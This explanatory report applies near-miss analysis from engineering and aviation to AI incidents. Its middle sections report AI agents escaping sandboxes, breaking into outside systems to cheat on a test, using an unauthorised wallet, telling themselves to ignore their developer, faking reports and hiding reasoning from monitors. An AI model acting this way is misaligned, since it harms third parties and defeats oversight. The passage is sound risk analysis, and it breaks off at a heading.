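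Personal experience can mislead people even without a near miss. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the probabilities, and the others pressed buttons to see sample outcomes for as long as they liked. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned from samples.

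The typical student in the second group drew only about 15 samples from the two options combined. A student who drew seven of them from the gamble had a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covering more than 6,000 participants, confirmed that the two groups choose differently. It found that the largest cause was small samples, a problem that nobody can fix by sampling for longer when the loss is a catastrophe.

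### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They found more damage after several later flights, all of which returned safely.

Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, took the damage seriously enough to measure it and run tests. In one case, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Because tests suggested that a ring would fail only when the erosion reached the full radius, NASA said this gave a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that a structure has a safety factor only if it carries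 the expected load without damage. Any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no sound basis for predicting how deep the next erosion would be.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalisation of deviance. On Vaughan's account, engineers analysed each new sign of damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recorded their reasons. They then came to expect this damage and judged the next flight against it. In her view, managers did not knowingly break the rules and gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have solved the problem, because conscientious people following the procedures had judged the risk acceptable.

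On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold. The coldest earlier flight, at 12°C, had the worst leak of gas past an O-ring. But one of the warmest flights also had O-ring damage, and the group saw no clear link with temperature when it compared only the flights with damage. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A booster joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

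The commission later included the undamaged flights in the comparison. O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence available before the accident, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff afterwards. Even so, the analysis needed the undamaged flights as much as the damaged ones. The safe return of all 24 flights was little reassurance by itself, because it was consistent with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight.

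### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose 1977 event resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, had another close call in March 2002. Workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water had leaked through the crack, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The lining was designed to protect the lid from corrosion, not to withstand that pressure alone.

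The signs had been visible for years. Staff had seen boric acid on the lid during earlier shutdowns, and by 2000 some of it was the colour of rust. Rust particles had also clogged air filters inside the building so quickly that workers had to change them every couple of days instead of about once a month. But the plant had a history of leaks from joints above the lid, which could explain the acid, and engineers believed that dry acid on hot steel would do little damage.

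Each explanation was plausible, but the plant could have tested them by cleaning the lid and inspecting the metal underneath. After another plant found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, the NRC wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. NRC analysts later estimated that the corrosion and cracking had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

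To act on a correct reading of its near misses, NASA would have had to delay flights and redesign a joint, whereas Davis-Besse mainly needed a thorough inspection. If two readings of a near miss imply different physical conditions in a machine, a regulator can order an inspection without first deciding which reading is more likely.

### Hindsight and the last accident

The precursors to Challenger and Davis-Besse are easier to recognise now than they were at the time. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, jokes about the "great retrovisual acuity" with which people identify them. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes the underlying problem, hindsight bias. After an accident, people tend to think that anyone who had observed the system should have considered the accident likely or even inevitable.

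Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. This may well be true, but a manager can't work out from it how many near misses lead to disasters. Suppose that one plant in 1,000 will have a serious accident this year, and that a certain warning sign appears at 80 percent of the plants that are about to have an accident and at 10 percent of the others. After an accident, investigators would usually find that the sign had been present, and they might call it an obvious warning. Yet in every 1,000 plants, about 100 with no accident coming would also show the sign, so a plant with the sign would have less than a 1 percent chance of an accident. Inspecting all the plants with the sign could still be worthwhile, but closing them would be much harder to justify.

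According to the National Academy of Engineering, a narrow definition of a reportable event misses dangers that nobody anticipated, but a broad one can overwhelm analysts with false alarms and lead staff to think the reporting system has little value. A precise definition may be impossible for a new technology, because nobody yet knows which events matter.

Some organisations overreact to one disaster, and rules designed closely around it can make a different one easier. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that a pilot could lock from inside. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, but nobody can count the hijackings they deterred.

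### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has done better than most industries at learning from near misses, partly because it once failed to share one and a fatal crash followed. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Connell (2004), in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

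In April 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. This separation helps because the people who know most about a near miss often helped cause it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report voluntarily, and NASA removes the names of people and airlines. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, insisted on strong immunity to get people to talk.

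Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that the immunity has limits. The FAA may still take action over a violation that a pilot has reported, but it won't suspend the pilot's licence. The system does not cover accidents or deliberate violations. By contrast, pilots who report to the FAA's own system for near collisions can be punished on the basis of their reports. Some pilots seem to file only a few lines to protect themselves, but others describe dangers in detail even when they have broken no rule and gain nothing from reporting.

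Retired pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports, sometimes call people back for details, and search for similar events. By the early 2000s the system was receiving about 38,000 reports a year. Pooling them helps analysts see a pattern in events that any one airline might consider isolated. Reports showed, for example, that drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a dangerous distraction, which led to rules limiting such distractions. The system also publishes a newsletter, so people can see that their reports are being used.

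Analysts can recognise a danger without being able to make anyone fix it. Reports showed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they kept the required distance. The warning didn't reach the right officials at the FAA, which took no corrective action until several accidents had happened. Tamuz contrasts this with a programme at American Airlines, where managers, the pilots' union and FAA officials reviewed reports together and could change training and procedures directly. However, they had only one airline's reports to learn from.

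Definitions can also keep near misses from being reported. Controllers did not report one near miss over New York's LaGuardia Airport because it didn't meet the formal definition of an operational error. Officials also recorded cases of aircraft flying too close together in separate databases, depending on whether they blamed the controller or the pilot, which made it harder to find causes common to both.

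Voluntary reports are a poor basis for the precursor formula. Their number changes with people's incentives to report, so a doubling may mean twice as many near misses or more trust in the reporting system. Automatic monitoring gives more reliable counts but reveals less about why an event happened. US nuclear regulators get closer to a full count through compulsory reporting.

The strongest evidence for confidential reporting is the list of hazards it has uncovered, because its effect on the accident rate is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training. Management also affects what an organisation notices. A study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, described by Design World, found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

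### Samples of one or fewer

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, considers how organisations can learn when they have almost no accidents to study. They can examine each event in more detail and ask people with different knowledge and interests to interpret it. They can also study events that almost happened. The National Academy of Engineering uses the paper's term "small histories" for near misses, which let an organisation experience parts of an accident it has never had. People can also work through imagined accidents, as nuclear engineers do when they follow the branches of an event tree.

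March and colleagues recognised that an organisation can agree on the wrong lesson. The engineers who accepted O-ring erosion had studied it closely and largely agreed with one another. Bringing in people with different interests makes such agreement less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer. The government's contractors and the nuclear industry had different interests, and when they scored the Browns Ferry fire, they could not agree on how close it had come to core damage.

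## Judging AI incidents as evidence of catastrophic risk

The groups that scored the Browns Ferry fire agreed on what the catastrophe would have been and which safety functions were there to prevent it. Analysts of AI incidents lack that agreement. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. Some people saw this as an early stage of a disaster, and others as a security failure that ordinary precautions would have prevented.

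### A test for precursors

An analyst can check whether an AI incident is a precursor in six steps.

1. Name the catastrophe and write down the chain of events that would lead to it.
2. Find the last link in the chain that the incident reached.
3. List the barriers that held, and note which worked by design and which by luck.
4. Find the exposure, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out in the same period.
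5. Ask whether the next model changes the odds.
6. State a range for the conditional probability of catastrophe, with a reason for each end.

Step 1 excludes many incidents. When Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, it had no way to carry out the threats, so it is hard to name a catastrophe they would have led to. Whether an incident counts as a precursor also depends on which catastrophe the analyst has in mind. An agent's break-in to a hospital's records may be a precursor to AI escaping human control, but not to an engineered pandemic.

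### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

The most severe case so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They left messages for one another, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained some private data. They were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed in their messages.

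The Medicare case was smaller. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September.

Suppose the catastrophe is a loss of control, in which AI agents do enormous damage before anyone can stop them. One possible path to it has six steps.

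| Link in the chain | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do something nobody authorised | Yes | Yes |
| They get out of an environment meant to contain them | Yes | Not reported |
| They break into outside systems | Yes | Yes, one portal |
| They carry on despite attempts to stop them | Partly: they regained internet access after a repair | No |
| They seek lasting control or mass damage | No, they wanted test answers | No, the agent wanted spending data |
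| The damage becomes catastrophic before anyone can stop it | No | No |

On this chain, the Hugging Face incident is a fairly advanced precursor, and the Medicare breach is a weaker one. Someone who thinks agents will never seek lasting control would reject the chain, and neither incident could prove them wrong.

One barrier at OpenAI worked as designed. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the staff began to shut down the tests, nine days after the agents had turned to Hugging Face. Some agents had also refused to take part in the break-in. But the agents' narrow aim, which OpenAI had not built in as a safeguard, probably limited the damage at least as much. In the Medicare case, no official could have intervened for about three months, so the agent probably stopped because it had finished its research.

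OpenAI also ran these tests without other barriers, namely the safeguards it uses for customers and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is useful evidence about barriers because it comes from an experiment rather than opinion. It may be too favourable, though, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

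The next model could raise or lower the odds. OpenAI has since trained its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, a later model not involved in the incident, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tests also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than earlier models' did. A hundredfold reduction measured on one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

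### The other published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

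Some of the cases don't belong on the same chain. Models that invented missing data or hid mistakes were dishonest, but this didn't get them any closer to an outside system. Other cases are relevant to links that the Hugging Face agents hardly reached. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote notes for its own later use, with instructions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such notes. They did no reported harm, but a model that ignores its developer is harder to stop, so for this catastrophe the notes may be more worrying than the payment.

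The delay in finding these cases is evidence about monitoring as a barrier. All four cases that OpenAI added in October took place in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. A monitor that finds a break-in after two months can help investigators but can't stop the agent.

### Why more cases don't narrow the estimate

To turn the Hugging Face incident into a number, an analyst needs a probability for each of the last three links, counting the fourth, which the agents reached only in part. Nobody has data for these. Suppose one analyst gives each link a 1 in 10 chance and another gives each 1 in 100. Their conditional probabilities are

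0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

The analyst with the lower figure can point out that the agents had fewer safeguards than usual and a narrow aim, and that many security experts say basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. The analyst with the higher figure can point to how many barriers failed together and how long the agents went unnoticed.

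The lower calculation also assumes that the links are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that sought lasting control would have a strong reason to resist being stopped and might be good at it. If the chance of such an aim is still 1 in 100, but each of the other two links has an even chance once an agent has that aim, the result is 1 in 400. That is 2,500 times the 1 in a million from the lower calculation.

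Now suppose, generously, that all 19 published cases are precursors of the same kind. The precursor formula adds up their conditional probabilities:

19 × 0.000001 = 0.000019 expected catastrophes

19 × 0.001 = 0.019 expected catastrophes

If the first figure is right, the published cases hardly matter. The second would mean that less than a year of one company's incidents carried about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, which few people would accept. Both figures would double if OpenAI published another 19 cases, but they would still differ by a factor of 1,000.

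A very large number of incidents without a catastrophe would be slightly more informative. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm outside the companies. If there were 20,000 and none led to catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the average chance that an incident would lead to catastrophe. That rules out an average of 1 in 1,000, but the worst incident could still have been much riskier than the average. If 19,999 incidents each had a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe and one had a 1 in 100 chance, that one would account for 83 percent of the total risk, and the average would still be far below the bound. Among US reactor events, too, a few accounted for most of the total risk.

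Exposure figures are just as poor. Mills's sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, or more. Dividing tens of thousands of incidents by hundreds of thousands of tests gives a rate of anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent, and some of the incidents happened outside tests. The tests also vary in purpose. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, but Anthropic had designed the tasks so that a model could solve them only by escaping. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, such as a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet.

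*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that analysts decline to estimate harm or exposure when the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude. By that standard, nobody should publish a single conditional probability for the Hugging Face incident. Analysts can still rank incidents by how many links they reached and identify which barriers failed. Testing those barriers, as OpenAI did when it repeated the experiment with its usual safeguards, can narrow the range in a way that observing more incidents can't.

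### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Deliberate attacks raise a different worry, because the attacker supplies the harmful aim. A catastrophic attack might cut off electricity or water to a large region for weeks. The attacker would have to get into a utility's office network, move to the equipment that runs the plant, and cause lasting damage. Engineers would also have to fail to restore service by hand.

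Official reports from that autumn mostly concern the early links. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least about eightfold.

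The risk of catastrophe didn't necessarily rise eightfold too. Many of the Japanese breaches are only thought to involve AI, and stealing a customer list doesn't bring an attacker closer to causing a blackout. The additional attacks may also be less dangerous than the old ones. Suppose that 1,000 attacks a month each have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI adds 7,000 clumsier ones with a 1 in a billion chance each. This eightfold increase in attacks would raise the risk by 7 percent.

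An FBI warning on 5 December is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Targeting is only an early step toward a catastrophe, and the warning doesn't establish how many attackers reached the equipment that runs a plant. To use these attacks as precursors, analysts would need to know how many reached that equipment and which barriers remained. Utilities could supply both pieces of information. Cyberattacks are therefore the AI risk most like reactor accidents, because the targets are known systems with known backups.

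If AI lets one group attack many utilities at once, their backups may fail together. A utility that normally borrows staff and spare parts from its neighbours would find them dealing with the same emergency. But the next model might help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage in finding and fixing flaws, but that the advantage may be temporary. OpenAI sells AI tools for this work, so it has an interest in this view, and the count of attacks doesn't show whether the view is right.

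### Biology, where trials replace incidents

There are few known incidents of people using AI to try to make a biological weapon, so analysts can't score them as they might score cyberattacks. Researchers can instead test one step of the process in a controlled trial.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, which is not a significant difference.

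This is better evidence than a clean record because the researchers created the exposure themselves and had a comparison group. It also tests practical skill, which written exams for models don't, so it comes closer to what companies needed to know when they added safeguards in 2025.

But the null result doesn't show that AI had no effect. Those percentages mean that four people finished with AI and five without. With so few successes, the 95 percent interval includes everything from a completion rate with AI about a fifth of the rate without it to one nearly three times as high. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four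 times as many as they had.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. If the older models had helped a great deal, newer ones would almost certainly help too. The trial found no clear help from the older models, but newer ones could still help, because a model may become very useful only once it can guide somebody through the hardest step. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with each major model, and because a trial can take months, people may have stopped using the model by the time the results are out.

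A positive result would not give the probability of a catastrophe either. The trial covers only novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less from the same help. It also doesn't test whether anyone wants to make such a weapon or whether the weapon would spread. Still, each repeated trial would improve the estimate for one step toward a catastrophe without waiting for an attack to harm people.

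### What incident databases count

The public databases where one might look for precursors define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, includes events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident as an event that led to harm, but its online monitor also lists "hazards", which can be very far from an event. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), records a company's warning about models it had not yet released and has a computer-generated classification. A total of the monitor's entries would therefore combine warnings with actual harm.

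Both databases rely heavily on news reports, which Mengesha and colleagues point out over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widespread harms. News reports also miss events that harmed nobody and that no journalist heard about, a more serious omission for judging catastrophic risk. The incident count can rise because each use of AI has become more dangerous, but it can also rise without AI becoming less safe, because people use AI more or report more of what happens.

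Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024, each representing one case, and twelve for 2025, together representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individual people and three were safety tests, so nearly all the cases must have come from the remaining three, each of which described many users. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The apparent number of cases therefore rose by a factor of thousands because one company published a figure.

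Repeated failures cause a similar problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. In September, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on a German programming wiki. OpenAI said it had considered this similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Grouping failures this way is defensible when describing a type of failure, but the precursor formula requires the number of times it happened.

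*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is closer to what the precursor test requires. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide. Twenty-five cases involved both. The scores don't depend on how much harm resulted, so the list can include near misses. But they cover only the agent's conduct, not the remaining barriers to greater harm. The 44 cases also can't be turned into a rate, because the list doesn't include how much agents were used overall.

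Even the dates in OpenAI's disclosures are uncertain. In September, Fried and Sabin dated the earliest case to the previous October, but a month later Forlini dated it to January. The difference changes the observation period by about three months, roughly a third.

### What the law requires companies to report

US nuclear regulators can count precursors because plant owners must report failures that hurt nobody. The main AI laws demand much less.

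| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control or access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | Covered only for some deception |
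| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | The same incidents as in California | Covered only for some deception |

Under the EU law, companies have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are short, but they apply only to events that the laws cover.

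The Hugging Face incident caused no deaths or injuries, so most of the California definition doesn't apply to it. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if doing so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's model that told itself to ignore its developer might qualify. But a company could reasonably answer that nobody can show a material increase in a risk that can't be estimated. The clause was a sensible attempt to include near misses, but its last condition depends on estimating the risk, which incident reports are supposed to help people do.

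Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. European rules may not cover them either, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses.

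OpenAI has filled part of this gap voluntarily. Since September, any employee can flag a suspected case, and employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations take longer, and they are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about. The deadlines also don't apply to incidents OpenAI hasn't noticed. Comparing companies by how many cases they publish would penalise companies for disclosing more, because one that publishes 19 cases will look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none.

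### What companies and governments did next

Supporters of the precursor reply can point out that OpenAI changed its practices after an incident that fell far short of a catastrophe. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It extended its monitoring to many more tests, which takes extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that being monitored. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. TechSpot reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of possible misbehaviour by its agents.

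In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training ran without live internet access, and staff could stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

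These steps were expensive and were taken although nobody had died, which is good evidence against the claim that only a catastrophe can make a company act. It is less clear how much the incident contributed to them. OpenAI attributed the first pause to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and it delayed GPT-6.1 because of pre-release tests. A company that tests its models carefully might have taken some of these steps without any break-in.

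The second pause also shows that the first repairs were incomplete. On 6 October, less than a week after training resumed, a model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. Other companies had incidents too, and all the leading developers signed a letter in favour of "pacing" their work. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

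Governments reacted more unevenly. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments. Under these, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and the government set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was planning tougher rules.

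The US commitments came within three months of the Hugging Face incident, far sooner than a major law could have. However, they are easier to abandon than a law, and the first deadline had not arrived by early December, so there was little to judge the commitments by.

OpenAI's own account gives the strongest reason to doubt that small incidents reliably prompt action. In late May, about six weeks before the agents targeted Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access it should not have had. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the system, and the tests resumed because the people leading the response did not know about the messages or what they meant. As with the O-rings and the reactor lid, people had seen the warning and had an ordinary explanation for the trouble. OpenAI made its most expensive changes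 only after its agents had broken into another company.

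## Choosing safeguards without frequency data

A government may have to decide whether to pay for a safeguard when no incident record can tell it how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly risk, p, of a harm costing $1 trillion. On average it prevents 0.5 × p × $1 trillion of losses a year, so it pays for itself if

p > 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.002

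or 0.2 percent a year. More generally, the break-even risk is

p = C / (f × H)

where C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, f is the fraction of the risk it removes and H is the size of the harm.

Suppose one analyst puts the risk at 2 percent a year and another puts it at 0.02 percent. The first expects the safeguard to prevent $10 billion of losses a year, ten times its cost, while the second expects it to prevent $100 million, a tenth of its cost. Four years without a catastrophe do little to show which analyst is right. By the rule of three, it would take 1,500 years without one to show that the risk is below the break-even line.

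The other quantities in the formula are easier to learn about. Engineers can estimate f by testing a safeguard, and insurers have experience estimating H. Sometimes estimates of f and H are enough to decide. If the same safeguard removed only 1 percent of the risk, it would pay for itself only if the yearly risk were above 10 percent, and few people believe the risk is that high.

### Acting on expert probabilities

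One answer is to use the best available judgment of p and choose the option with the highest expected value. Supporters say that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to name a number. If it rejects the safeguard because of its cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.2 percent.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments continued as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance for dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent.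 With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10 percent.

A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. For a $100 billion harm, the break-even risk of the $1 billion safeguard is 2 percent, so the experts' figure is barely above it. For a million deaths, valued at $10 million each (roughly what US agencies use), the break-even risk is 0.02 percent, and the safeguard is clearly worth its cost. The case for the safeguard therefore depends heavily on which catastrophe the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different ones, and describe the results as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

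These forecasts run to late 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by then would be at least 85 percent. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it can't be below the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone. Five years without a catastrophe would be evidence against the panel's forecasts, although people might disagree about whether some of the less tangible harms, such as a collapse of democratic norms, had occurred.

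A deeper objection is that a large enough harm can justify spending on even a tiny risk. If H is $1,000 trillion, the break-even risk falls to one in 500,000, and if H includes everyone who might ever live, almost any story about extinction justifies almost any expense. Defenders of expected value can reply that equally speculative stories support the opposite conclusion, since AI might also prevent an extinction. This is a good reason to distrust calculations that depend on tiny probabilities, but not to ignore a 2 percent risk of a $1 trillion harm.

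### Guarding against the worst case

The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) recommends a maximin strategy for AI because AI's future is uncertain and many experts think it could be catastrophic. Tokson says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, which slightly overstates the evidence. In the largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), 38 to 51 percent did so, depending on how the question was worded.

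Strict maximin would reject the $1 billion safeguard. A safeguard that halves the risk can still fail, and the worst outcome is then a $1 trillion catastrophe plus the $1 billion, compared with the catastrophe alone if there is no safeguard. Strict maximin therefore favours only measures that rule out the catastrophe, whatever they cost. Tokson's looser version supports rules that reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe. This is more sensible, but deciding whether a risk is meaningful takes at least a rough idea of its probability.

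The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic objection to maximin in 1975. Somebody in New York has a choice between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take it. Since the plane could crash, maximin requires choosing the dull job.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulating a technology also creates risks. For example, a ban on a medical AI system could leave people without treatment. Sunstein still defended a narrower principle for catastrophes, and developed it in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under this principle, a government should take special precautions when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, but it should still consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

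One way to apply this is to compare the two possible mistakes. Turning down the safeguard when the risk is 2 percent loses $9 billion a year, after subtracting the safeguard's cost. Buying it when the risk is 0.02 percent wastes $0.9 billion. The first mistake is ten times worse, so a cautious government would buy the safeguard without deciding which analyst is right. But if the highest credible estimate were 0.25 percent, turning the safeguard down would lose at most $0.25 billion, and a cautious government would do without it. A government using Sunstein's principle needs to know less about the probability, but it still needs a credible range.

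### Trial and error

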